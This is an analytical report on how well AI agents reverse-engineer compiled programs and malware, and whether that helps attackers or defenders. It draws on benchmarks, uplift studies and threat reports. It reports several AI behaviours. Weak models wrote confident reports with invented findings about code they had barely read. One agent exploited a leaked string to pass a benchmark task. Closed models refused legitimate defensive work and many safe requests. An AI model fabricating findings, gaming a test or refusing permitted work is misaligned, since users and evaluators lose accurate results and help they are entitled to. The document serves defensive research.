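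In another experiment, the models received the whole program at once and had no tools. Decompiled code from IDA Pro raised the average score by 2.09 points on RPC and 0.84 on Secrets. Assembly code from the same tool did not improve the average score by a statistically significant amount on either program. This fits the view that decompiled code is a practical middle ground, at least for weaker models. The three leading proprietary models, as a group, did not improve significantly when given all the decompiled code at once.

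The larger gain from receiving everything at once suggests that many weaker models had more trouble finding the right code than reading it. Gemma 4 31B scored 3.2 on RPC with tools but 6.8 with the full IDA Pro output, within a point of the top people on the same test. Of the 17 runs that scored zero, 12 made at most two useful tool calls. The models in those runs still wrote complete reports, inventing findings about code they had hardly examined.

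### How agents move through a program

People and strong agents looked at similar shares of the two programs but moved through them very differently. On RPC, the top people mostly followed calls from one function to another and kept returning to functions they had already seen. In a typical session, 86 per cent of their function views were repeats, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. These agents jumped to an unconnected function at a different level of the program in 82 per cent of their moves, compared with 7 per cent for people. The same pattern appeared on Secrets, though the difference in jumps was smaller.

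People also renamed functions and added comments as they learned what the code did. The most successful agents had tools for this but never used them, probably because the code they had read was still in their context, the text a model can take into account at once. Doria and colleagues call the agents' approach "greedy fetching". It works well on a small program because the agent can collect nearly all the code and then reason about it.

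To find out how often this would be possible with ordinary software, the researchers decompiled 4,000 real binaries, 1,000 each from Windows system files, Windows applications, Linux system files and Linux applications. The share of binaries too large to fit in a context of a million tokens ranged from 1.9 per cent for Linux system files to 39.1 per cent for Windows applications. Assembly code took up about twice as much space as decompiled code.

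These figures measure whether the code fits, not whether a model would understand it. They also leave out binaries in which a packer or software framework hides the real code. An agent can still analyse a program that doesn't fit by reading selected parts, as the models in TRIAGE-CPG did, but it has to choose the right parts and keep track of what it has learned.

### Private programs

The source code of RPC and Secrets was public before some of the models finished training, so Doria and colleagues could not rule out that those models remembered it. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with SRE-Bench, a benchmark of 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch and have kept private. The work took more than 5,000 hours. DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* project page explains that a model's score reflects memory rather than ability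 if it recognises the program.

The programs average about 16,900 lines of code. Sixteen of them come in 16 versions each, which differ in compiler settings, whether names are kept, and whether the code is protected against analysis. Three others are firmware, the software built into a device, and come in two versions each. This makes 262 binaries with six tasks each, or 1,572 tasks in total. The agents had professional tools and, unlike those in Doria and colleagues' study, could run the programs.

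The tasks depend on the type of program. One type compresses files into its own format but can't unpack them, and the model has to write a decoder that restores six archives exactly. Another is a game with six hidden behaviours that the model has to trigger. The malware programs are harmless imitations that run in a sandbox, and the model has to write a tool that removes their traces without damaging other files. A convincing but wrong explanation scores nothing on these tasks, though it might have scored well in some of the earlier tests.

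Surface clues can still get into such a test. In an early version, one program contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text. An agent searched the text, found the name and located the trigger without analysing the code. The researchers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of five models on the 1 September leaderboard of Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026). Spence and colleagues now report results that include GPT-6 Astra, which is far ahead.

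| Model | Binaries graded | Average score on graded binaries | Fully solved, of those graded | Fully solved, of all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 92.4% | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 61.4% | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 43.0% | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 31.8% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 17.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 14.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
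| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 7.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |

The last column counts ungraded binaries as failures, as Vals AI does. Most of Grok 4.5's missing results came from running out of context, while GPT-6 Astra often refused tasks on safety grounds. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have understood the program, so 82.3 per cent is the better measure of ability and 56.9 per cent is the better measure of what a user would get. Both figures are imperfect because GPT-6 Astra had no graded results for the games, its weakest area in a later test.

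### What memory and size contribute

Spence and colleagues compared three compression programs to measure how much recognition and size affect the results. All three had the same eight unprotected builds. The first was a small private program of about 1,100 lines. The second was a version of gzip, a widely used compressor, with about 200 lines changed. The third was the benchmark's own compressor, which is private and large.

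| Program | Model | Builds fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small private program | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 minutes |
| Small private program | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7 minutes |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 minutes |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 minutes |
| Large private program | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 minutes |
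| Large private program | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 minutes |

Both models found the small program easy though neither could have seen it before, so models can understand a short program without having memorised it. The researchers conclude from the gzip result that models can recognise a larger program instead of analysing it. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The private compressor combines six modified algorithms with its own error correction, so it may be harder to understand than gzip even for someone who has seen neither. Knowing how gzip works would also help, even without having memorised its code. A cleaner test would use a public and a private program of equal size and difficulty.

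### Names and protection

Stripping lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50 to 71 per cent, but those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by only 10 to 15 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same in both conditions (5.39 and 5.36 out of 6). Weaker models seem to use names to find their way around the code, which the strongest model can do without them.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can follow what compiled code does. The programs were private, so GPT-6 Astra could not have memorized them, and removing the names made no real difference. Stripping can leave readable text and the names of library functions in a program. However, the protected versions were built from stripped programs with the libraries copied inside, which normally leaves few library function names. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 5.8 out of 6 on the same builds without protection.

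The protection itself was a much greater obstacle for most models. More than half of the methods had no public implementation that a model could have studied. On otherwise identical builds, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50. Claude Fable 5.1's average fell from 5.33 to 0.32, counting only the binaries that produced a graded result, so a model that understands ordinary compiled code very well may understand almost none of it when the code is disguised. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, though protection raised its cost per point by half.

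### Which programs remained difficult

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran some of their models internally, without safety restrictions or a spending limit. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 per cent of the binaries on a single attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1 per cent. The table shows single-attempt results averaged across the four programming languages, excluding the six firmware binaries.

| Model | Network protocols | File formats | Games | Malware imitations |
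|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.5% | 99.6% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.8% | 99.6% | 53.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 99.6% | 5.1% | 8.2% |

Claude Mythos 5.1 did as well as any model on protocols and file formats but failed almost completely on games and malware. One possible reason is that an agent can test its understanding of a file format by compressing a file and trying to restore it, but has no similar way to find out that it has overlooked a hidden behaviour in a game or a trace left by malware. Models in earlier tests also left important behaviours out of their explanations of malware.

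The malware tasks are also graded strictly. A cleanup tool earns a point for a type of malicious behaviour only if it removes all the traces, leaves harmless data alone and stops the behaviour from coming back. Some failures came from misunderstanding this requirement rather than the program. When the researchers added one sentence explaining how they graded cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on the whole benchmark rose from 76.3 to 82.1 per cent. If the malware binaries, about a quarter of the total, accounted for the entire gain, its success rate on them rose by about 24 percentage points.

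GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the binaries at least once in four attempts. But for 69 of the 262 binaries it gave both successful and unsuccessful answers, and telling them apart required a private grader, which an analyst would not have. Until researchers test whether a model can pick out its own correct answer, the 88.0 per cent figure is the better guide to practical use.

The benchmark's 262 binaries are also versions of only 19 programs, so many of a model's successes may come from understanding a single program. This makes the percentages less certain than they would be with 262 unrelated programs.

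### Why the two studies seem to disagree

GPT-5.5 Pro matched the best people in Doria and colleagues' study, while the standard GPT-5.5 fully solved only 3.8 per cent of the SRE-Bench binaries. The model versions differ, but the programs differ far more. Judging by the coverage figures in Doria and colleagues' study, RPC and Secrets have only about 27 and 17 functions. They also had no protection comparable to that of the SRE-Bench binaries, and the models had to explain them rather than write working software.

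In the comparison of compression programs, GPT-5.5 solved the small private one in every build, so it could understand a short, unprotected program it had never seen. Memory may have helped the models in Doria and colleagues' study, but they probably didn't need it. The results differed because of the programs' size and disguise, and by the autumn of 2026 the strongest models could handle a good deal of both.

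Real programs can be much larger still, and some commercial software has millions of lines.

### Recovering source code from finished programs

Agents can now sometimes produce working source code from a compiled program, which GPT-4 could rarely do even from obfuscated source in 2023. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild the chat program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and a sample of the backdoor TinyTurla-NG. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the researchers to add a feature to it. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps, for example in handling files stored online.

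The backdoor has the most detailed results. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code, which compiled to a file slightly larger than the original. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two files 92.8 per cent similar. The tool compares how the files are built, so Intezer compared the functions' behaviour separately. Intezer didn't publish how long the work took or what it cost. The agents also had vendor documentation, and their training data may have included reports on the malware.

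Another benchmark, MirrorCode, tests whether models can recreate whole programs without access to the source code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks. It rebuilt a toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. But no model completed any of the largest tasks. The original programs were open source, and the researchers could not rule out some help from memory.

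### Is static analysis still hard?

In June 2026, Raff and colleagues argued that generative AI had not made the same progress in static analysis as in language and images. One reason they gave was that programs can be very large. A single video game can exceed 40 gigabytes, while a resized copy of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million images, takes up 17. Most language models compare every token with every other, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Programs also jump from place to place, so related instructions may be far apart in the file.

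These are serious problems for a model that reads a whole binary from beginning to end. An agent with a decompiler can avoid much of the difficulty by fetching functions in any order. Raff and colleagues themselves considered such tools promising. GPT-6 Astra's performance on SRE-Bench suggests that, with the right tools, models can now handle size and scattered code in programs of moderate length.

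Raff and colleagues also warned against treating coding assistants as evidence of progress in malware analysis. A coding assistant has the source code and can run it to check its work, and nobody is trying to deceive it. The results of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 support this argument, because both were strong at security work on source code but fully solved less than a third of the graded binaries. GPT-6 Astra's results show that the gap between source code and binaries can close quickly.

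But SRE-Bench's agents could run the programs and never had to decide whether one was malicious, so the benchmark doesn't test static analysis as Raff and colleagues describe it. A model could understand every step of a program and still give the wrong verdict, as GPT-4 did with the encryption functions in KratosKnife.

Cost is another obstacle. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18 minutes and $13.50 per binary in the standard SRE-Bench test. Spence and colleagues cite about 732,000 new malicious samples a day, which would cost nearly $10 million to analyse at that price. Many samples closely resemble known malware, so cheaper methods could handle those and the agent could analyse only the unusual ones.

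Real attackers also respond to defences. They can keep changing their malware until an analyst's tools fail, and a sample may even contain text meant to mislead an AI analyst. SRE-Bench includes protection that the models had not seen before, but its programs do not change.

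## Does understanding malicious code help someone attack?

An explanation of malicious code harms nobody by itself. To conclude that models' ability to explain such code makes attacks more likely or more damaging, we need an argument with several steps:

1. Models understand malicious code.
2. People who use the models gain some of that understanding.
3. The understanding helps them adapt malicious code or build their own.
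4. A lack of this understanding is what holds some attackers back.
5. Defenders do not gain at least as much from the same ability.

The steps in this argument depend on one another. For example, if people can already build ransomware without studying anyone else's, even a perfect explanation of ransomware would help them little. But models could still be harmful if one step is weak, because they can also write code or carry out an intrusion without teaching the user anything.

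### Attackers can choose what they read

The strongest models of late 2026 understand a good deal of malicious code. GPT-6 Astra could follow private programs that experts had protected, and GPT-5.6 Sol worked through the whole Fast16 investigation.

Some of the weaknesses that models showed in earlier tests also matter less to an attacker than to a defender. Models often misjudge whether a program is malicious, but someone who takes a sample from a malware archive already knows that it is. Models have more trouble with large or disguised programs. A defender has to analyse whatever arrives, but an attacker who wants to learn can pick a small, readable program or one whose source code has leaked.

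Missing details are a bigger problem for an attacker. A reader of DeepSeek-V3's report on the Android rootkit, for example, would have learned what the malware achieved, but not how. A skilled attacker might learn most from the newest and best-protected malware, which is also the hardest for a model to explain fully.

### Do people learn from the model?

The 48 people whom Doria and colleagues compared with models came from an earlier study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much a model helps people understand a program. Half called themselves novices and half experts. Each person analysed both programs, RPC and Secrets, with a model's help on one of them, chosen at random. In total, they worked for 109 hours and used the models 1,517 times.

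The models were those of 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, built into the decompiler. Participants could ask for a summary of a function, better names for its variables or a search for security flaws, and they could also chat freely. Afterwards, they explained in writing how someone could obtain a secret that the program protected, and two researchers scored each explanation out of 8. The main measure was a rate:

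Comprehension rate = points for understanding / minutes spent

Novices scored 0.04 points per minute without a model and 0.07 with one, a rise of about 98 per cent when calculated from the unrounded scores. Experts averaged about 0.08, and the model made no significant difference to their scores. Novices with a model were not significantly slower to understand the code than experts, but with only 24 people in each group, this does not prove that they were equally fast.

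A novice's scoring rate can double without the novice understanding more of the code. Someone who earned 3 points in 75 minutes without a model and 3 points in 43 minutes with one would show the same rise, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, but would have learned no more. Novices averaged 3.12 points out of 8 across both conditions, so their explanations usually left out a lot. The difference matters for uplift because deeper understanding might let people attempt something previously beyond them, while speed helps those who would have understood the code anyway.

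Some novices hardly benefited. Basque and colleagues ranked participants by how many points per minute they scored on the program they analysed with a model. Novices made up five of the top ten and nine of the bottom ten. The top ten scored 0.17 points per minute and the bottom ten 0.02, although both groups asked the model for help about equally often. The best performers tended to ask about a function when they first opened it and then move on, whereas the weakest kept asking about the same functions.

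With a model, the experts worked up to 2.4 times faster on standard algorithms, such as a common way of encoding data, but took at least three times as long on two functions that the researchers had designed themselves. The speedup is of limited use for learning what is new in a piece of malware, because the new part is unlikely to be a standard algorithm.

Three participants also described a nonexistent security flaw in RPC after a model suggested it, and they spent at least 231 per cent more time than average on the functions concerned. Participants who used the flaw-finding feature more tended to understand less, though they may have turned to it because they were already stuck. Overall, mistakes were no more common with a model than without one, and ten explanations in each condition contained at least one mistake.

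A model can also do work without its user learning from it. Novices' copies of a program contained an average of 67 recovered names, comments and data types when they used a model, compared with 41 when they didn't. The labels that people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but the model's labels were not. Basque and colleagues suggest that people learn by choosing a name, because they have to commit to an idea of what the code does.

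The results apply best to people who know something about reverse engineering. The "novices" had two years of experience on average, and the researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts. The two programs were not malware, were not disguised, and had fewer than 500 lines of source code each. The experiment did not test how much a complete beginner would learn from real malware.

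Raff and colleagues mistakenly cite a study of beginners as evidence that generative AI did not help security professionals, a claim that Help Net Security repeated. In that study, *I'm trying to learn…and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) observed 37 beginners who tried to find and exploit a flaw in small practice programs, with a hint every ten minutes. The interviews took place between April 2023 and April 2024. Twelve of the beginners chose to use language models, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use them. We therefore cannot use the study to determine whether models help professionals or how much they help beginners.

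It does show why help from a model may not lead to understanding. One beginner accepted a wrong conversion of a number into text and built the next step on it. Seven others discarded correct answers because they feared the model had made them up. Another had a model solve one of the exercises but could not accurately explain why the solution worked.

That last outcome might be good enough for an attacker, because a working result can be useful to someone who does not understand it. The argument assumes that people need to understand malicious code before they can use what a model tells them. That assumption matters more now than when Basque and colleagues ran their experiment, because by 2026 agents could match the best of the 48 participants on the same two programs with no human help. A novice with such an agent could get a much better explanation than GPT-4o offered, though they might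 not understand it or need to.

### From reading code to building it

Building a program takes work that reading one doesn't, such as choosing a design, making all the parts work together and testing the result on machines like the intended target. A reader has the finished program to examine, and can learn something even from a partly correct explanation. Adapting somebody else's malware is in between, because much of the work is done, but the program usually serves its original operators and a new user would have to change that without breaking the rest.

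Models used to be much better at reading code than at writing it. That gap has narrowed so much that in 2026, agents rebuilt source code for the TinyTurla-NG backdoor.

Models don't necessarily learn to build malware by reading it, because most of what ransomware does is ordinary programming. A model that can write a backup tool can already write code to go through folders, encrypt files and send them to a server, and it would have these skills even if it had never seen any malware. Training on malware should matter more for techniques that legitimate software seldom uses, such as interfering with security products.

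*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks, each with three phases, to see how reading relates to building. The tasks concern vulnerabilities rather than malware. A vulnerability is a flaw in a legitimate program, and an exploit uses that flaw to do something the program's owner never allowed, such as reading private data. The researchers could check whether the models' answers were accurate for 401 of the 1,290 phases.

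| Phase | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Phases checked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The program's source code | The type and location of a flaw | 190 |
| Proof of concept | The source code and a description of the flaw | A minimal demonstration that the flaw is real | 125 |
| Exploit | The source code and a description of the flaw | A way to achieve something harmful with it | 86 |

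A proof of concept may only make a program crash, or it may be nearly a finished attack. Three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning less work left for an attacker. Saebo and colleagues counted all analyses, and proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, as safe requests. They counted all exploits, and proofs of concept rated 3 or 4, as risky.

The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, succeeded on 62 to 68 per cent of the safe requests and 59 to 64 per cent of the risky ones. Success rates fell much more for the seven closed models, which companies run on their own servers. Five completed no risky requests because they refused every proof of concept and every exploit. Of the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 21.6 per cent of the risky requests and GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41.4 per cent. Nearly all the refusals came from the companies' filters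 or from an automatic switch to another model. The drop therefore mostly measures restrictions on use, and is weak evidence about whether these models find exploiting a flaw harder than explaining it.

The open-weight results show that the same models can now both explain flaws and exploit them, but not that success at explaining a flaw leads to success at exploiting it. In the analysis phase, the model has to find the flaw in files the researchers point it to, while in the other two phases it is given a description of the flaw from the start. Each phase also starts fresh, so the model can't build on its own analysis. The tasks differ too, since one collection supplied 70 of the checked analyses but none of the checked demonstrations or exploits. Similar success rates could therefore mean only that the phases were about equally hard.

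A smaller experiment tested directly whether two open-weight models were better at producing exploits when given a working proof of concept.

| Model | Rating of the proof of concept | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 3 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 4 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

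The demonstrations helped, and they greatly reduced how much text the models had to process. But those rated 4 were already close to finished attacks, so it is unsurprising that they led to more exploits. Saebo and colleagues found that the main increase began at a rating of 3, which suggests that a demonstration that only shows a flaw is real helps an attacker much less. Even with only the source code and the description, the models succeeded in more than half of the attempts in the table.

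That description is the closest thing in the experiment to an explanation of malicious code, but the models received it in both conditions, so we can't tell how much it contributed. A direct test would give one group of people a harmless imitation of malware with an accurate explanation, give another group only the program, and compare how well each group could change the program.

The comparison between malware and vulnerabilities is also weaker because an attacker who learns how someone else's malware works still needs a way to get such a tool onto a victim's machine. An attacker who learns about an unpatched flaw already knows of a weakness in programs that people still use.

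### What do attackers lack?

How much a model helps a person attack depends on what that person could do without it. Anyone can download Ghidra and capa, and public archives contain malware samples and source code. Security companies publish detailed reports on important samples. Criminals who can't program can pay for malware that others write and maintain, and this market existed well before today's models.

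These alternatives are not equally useful to everyone. Ghidra takes skill and time to use well, while a model is easier to use and people can ask it about the particular code in front of them. Raff and colleagues add that knowledge may matter more here than in some other fields, because nobody needs a licence to use a computer. Someone with instructions for a dangerous chemical still needs equipment, practical skill and materials, and the authorities control access to some of those materials.

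But most intrusions do not seem to depend on malware. Raff and colleagues cite a CrowdStrike finding that less than 20 per cent of attempted breaches used it. Attackers can log in with stolen passwords, for example. The interviewer in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* remarked that attackers were rarely short of code, and that access, infrastructure and making money from a break-in were harder. Lindsay Kaye, the analyst interviewed, said that models do make malware developers' work easier, but put more emphasis on how models help criminals work at a larger scale, for instance by producing fraudulent messages and sorting through stolen data.

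#### Many samples, few victims

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It searched the company's records and found that only 12 of the samples, or 3 per cent, had appeared on customers' computers. Most of the others were research code, copies that companies had used to test their own defences, or conventional malware with the name of an AI product attached.

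Even the 12 samples were not all written with a model's help. One was included only because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams believe a model partly wrote. Its developers compiled all seven within six days, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of fast, model-assisted work. The most widespread sample, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations.

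Unit 42 concludes that AI makes malware easier to create, but that attackers have not yet used it to solve the separate problem of getting malware to work against a defended organisation. The figures are consistent with this but can't establish it. Unit 42 didn't compare these samples with ordinary malware, and many ordinary samples in public collections may never reach one company's customers either. The records end in June 2025, more than a year before publication, so they predate the agents of 2026. Unit 42 could also search only for samples that somebody had already found.

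Arctic Wolf, another security company, found far more activity. Between February 2025 and February 2026, it collected 22,331 files from malware repositories that matched its rules for detecting AI use. The rules were based on signs such as tutorial-style comments, emojis and source references left over from a chatbot's web search. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4 per cent of the files to known attack groups or campaigns, and it attributed most of the rest to unknown or less skilled people. It believes that models let beginners produce working malware they could not have built before.

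This would be good evidence that a lack of skill had been holding people back if we knew what they could do without a model, but we can't learn that from the files. Some of the files would not run, including several that tried to load an existing Windows program as if it were a Python library. Arctic Wolf sees these failures as a stage in learning, since a beginner can keep asking a model for corrections until the code works. They could equally come from people who never got any further. Searching for leftover comments and emojis is also more likely to find files by careless people, because careful ones would remove them.

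The two companies' findings conflict less than they appear to, because Arctic Wolf counted files that people had created and Unit 42 counted samples that had reached customers. Many people could be producing malware with models while few of them manage to use it.

#### What attackers ask models to do

Model developers can see some of the work that goes into a file before it is finished. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found malware development in 560 accounts (67 per cent) and attempts to make files harder to read or detect in 65 per cent. Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used the model to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

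Work on tools and malware became less common in the second half of the year, while activities that normally follow a break-in, such as looking for user accounts, became more common. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as at least medium risk rose from 33 to 56 per cent, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

Guru and colleagues also examined whether more skilled users posed a greater risk. After they removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. We would expect this if models made up for a lack of skill. But the score measures how concerning an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. It adds up the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so an account can score highly on some of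 these without having harmed anyone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further and argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It defines uplift as the additional harm that AI makes possible through speed, scale and depth. In its case studies, lone criminals and a politically motivated hacker attacked many victims in campaigns that Anthropic believes would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop notes that Chinese undergraduates ran another of the operations, which produced exploits.

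These cases are stronger evidence than collections of files, because investigators could see both the model's work and its effects on real victims. But they are a poor guide to how common such uplift is, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases and had to estimate what the same people would have achieved without a model. Some of the attackers were already skilled, including a Russian espionage group that mainly gained speed. When a security product detected its malware, the group's agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection.

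Google has seen a similar range of uses. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* adds that government-backed groups used models to write scripts and research publicly known vulnerabilities. By May, Google was describing use on an industrial scale. It also announced that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown flaw) that it believes was developed with AI. Google says it may have prevented the attack, which was meant to reach many victims.

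This is good evidence that attackers use models widely in malware work and benefit from them, but weaker evidence that they needed a model to understand malicious code. The figures for the banned accounts mostly concern writing and operating malware rather than having it explained. People can also overestimate how much a tool helps them. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, many experts rated the model's features as useful even though their own measured performance hardly changed.

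Attackers do read other people's code, but much of it is ordinary software. The Russian group spent several days reverse engineering software stolen from the maker of a vision system for drones. Anthropic described a criminal who downloaded and decompiled 1.8 million Android apps to look for passwords and access keys that developers had left in them. The criminal searched with an existing scanning tool, which didn't require understanding what the apps did. A rule that stopped models from explaining malware would not have affected either project.

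The case that understanding malware helps attackers is therefore strongest for a fairly narrow group, those who know enough to adapt a program and have some way to use it but would struggle to work out how it functions. Complete beginners face too many other obstacles, unless an agent handles those too, and experts can already read the code. None of the evidence shows how large this middle group is.

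### Who has more unknown code to read?

Even if some attackers benefit, defenders may benefit more, because they have more unfamiliar malware to read. An attacker normally knows what their own malware does, or can ask the person who sold it to them. A defender has to work this out from the file, and hundreds of thousands of new malicious samples appear every day.

Defenders also have too few people to analyse malware. Raff and colleagues say that an analyst in a security centre may face hundreds or thousands of alerts, and that even an imperfect tool is valuable when a team can't get through its backlog. In one example they cite, agents took 46 minutes to analyse one fairly simple piece of malware, which is slow for a computer but may cost much less than an expert's time.

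Defenders can also reuse an explanation of malicious code. Once an analyst knows which files a program changes and which servers it contacts, a security company can protect all its customers against it. An attacker who studies the same program gains one more design to copy, and defenders may already recognise its behaviour. In its laboratory tests, Arctic Wolf blocked most of the AI-assisted samples before they could run, and Unit 42 found that none of its samples required a new method of detection. Both companies sell the products they were testing, but it is plausible that existing detection methods still work, because ransomware has to encrypt files however it is written.

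Which side gains more depends on the consequences as well as on how often each side reads malware. A defender has to deal with every serious weakness, while an attacker may need only one. A wrong answer also does less harm to an attacker, who can discard it and try again, than to a defender, who may leave an intruder in the network by trusting it. A model can therefore be accurate enough to help an attacker before a defender can safely rely on it.

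Other abilities may also change the balance between attackers and defenders. Understanding unfamiliar malware mainly helps defenders, but the Russian group's agents were rewriting malware that the group already had. If agents can rebuild malware faster than defenders can analyse it, attackers could gain an overall advantage even though defenders benefit more from understanding it. That would be a much stronger reason to worry about models writing and operating malware than to stop them from explaining it.

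Defenders benefit only if they can use the models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. According to Saebo and colleagues, frontier agents then refused to help Hugging Face with important defensive work, and its staff ran open-weight models themselves instead. In CyberDualEval's results, the five closed models that refused every risky request also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones, while the open-weight models rarely refused anything, regardless of who was asking.

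## How cyber risk assessments and access rules treat malware understanding

A developer that wants to help defenders such as Hugging Face's staff, but not their attackers, assesses before release whether a model is dangerous enough to need special restrictions. It then decides who may use the model for which kinds of work. The risk assessments hardly mention malware analysis, but the access rules cover it at length.

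### Thresholds

Several developers have published safety frameworks that describe the outcomes they want to prevent and how they will respond as models come closer to causing them. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the company's framework guards against two outcomes in cybersecurity. In Cyber 1, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. In Cyber 2, a model finds critical, unknown flaws in popular and well-secured software, and exploits them reliably before defenders can find and fix them.

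Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two tiers instead. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's testing, published at release.) A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known kinds of attack but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, in Tier 1, though it was getting closer to Tier 2.

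None of these thresholds includes reading code. A model that could explain any malware sample but couldn't break into a system would not cross any of them. Leaving out code reading is defensible, since there is little evidence that attackers are held back by a lack of malware explanations. But it means that developers test this skill only where an attack requires it.

The tests fall into three main kinds. Knowledge tests consist of questions about security. Capture-the-flag tasks often require the model to break into a small program. Simulated operations are the closest to a real attack and require many steps in a row, sometimes across a whole practice network.

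### Meta's Code World Model

Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta planned to release it with open weights, and compared it with three open-weight models from 2025 that represented what anyone could already download: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

| Test | Task | CWM | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-cyber | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 63.6% correct | 61.4–70.5% |
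| Cybench | 40 public capture-the-flag challenges | 10 solved | 7–11 |
| Hack The Box | Break into 10 practice machines | 0 | 0 |
| Native code exploitation | Attack private compiled programs, 12 tasks | 1 solved | 1–2 |

On the last three tests, each model had ten attempts of 15 minutes at every task, and one success was enough. This is a generous way to count. If a model has probability p of succeeding on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

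Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds on only 10 per cent of attempts would therefore solve about 65 per cent of such tasks. Meta chose this measure because attackers can keep trying. The measure also makes the low scores more convincing, because CWM failed 30 of the 40 Cybench challenges ten times each. On the practice machines, Meta told the models which kinds of flaw were present. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the answer so that it could attempt the next one. CWM still completed only 41 per cent of the steps on average.

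Scores on the knowledge test were a poor guide to scores on the practical ones. Of the four models, Llama 4 Maverick did best on the knowledge questions and worst on Cybench, and the reverse was true of gpt-oss-120b. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to assume that a model that knows about attacks can carry them out.

Meta's assessment of CWM gives little weight to reading compiled code. Reverse engineering is one of Cybench's six categories, but Meta published the results by difficulty rather than by category, so it is unclear whether CWM solved any reverse-engineering challenges. The native code tasks also involve binaries, but a model that fails to exploit a program scores zero, even if it understands the program perfectly. None of the tests involved explaining malware. Meta had helped build CyberSOCEval, which includes questions about malware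 and is meant to measure usefulness to defenders, but did not use it in this assessment.

The models also had only a command line and Python. Meta says that a fuller test would include other tools, such as reverse-engineering software, and that testing without them may have underestimated what the models could do.

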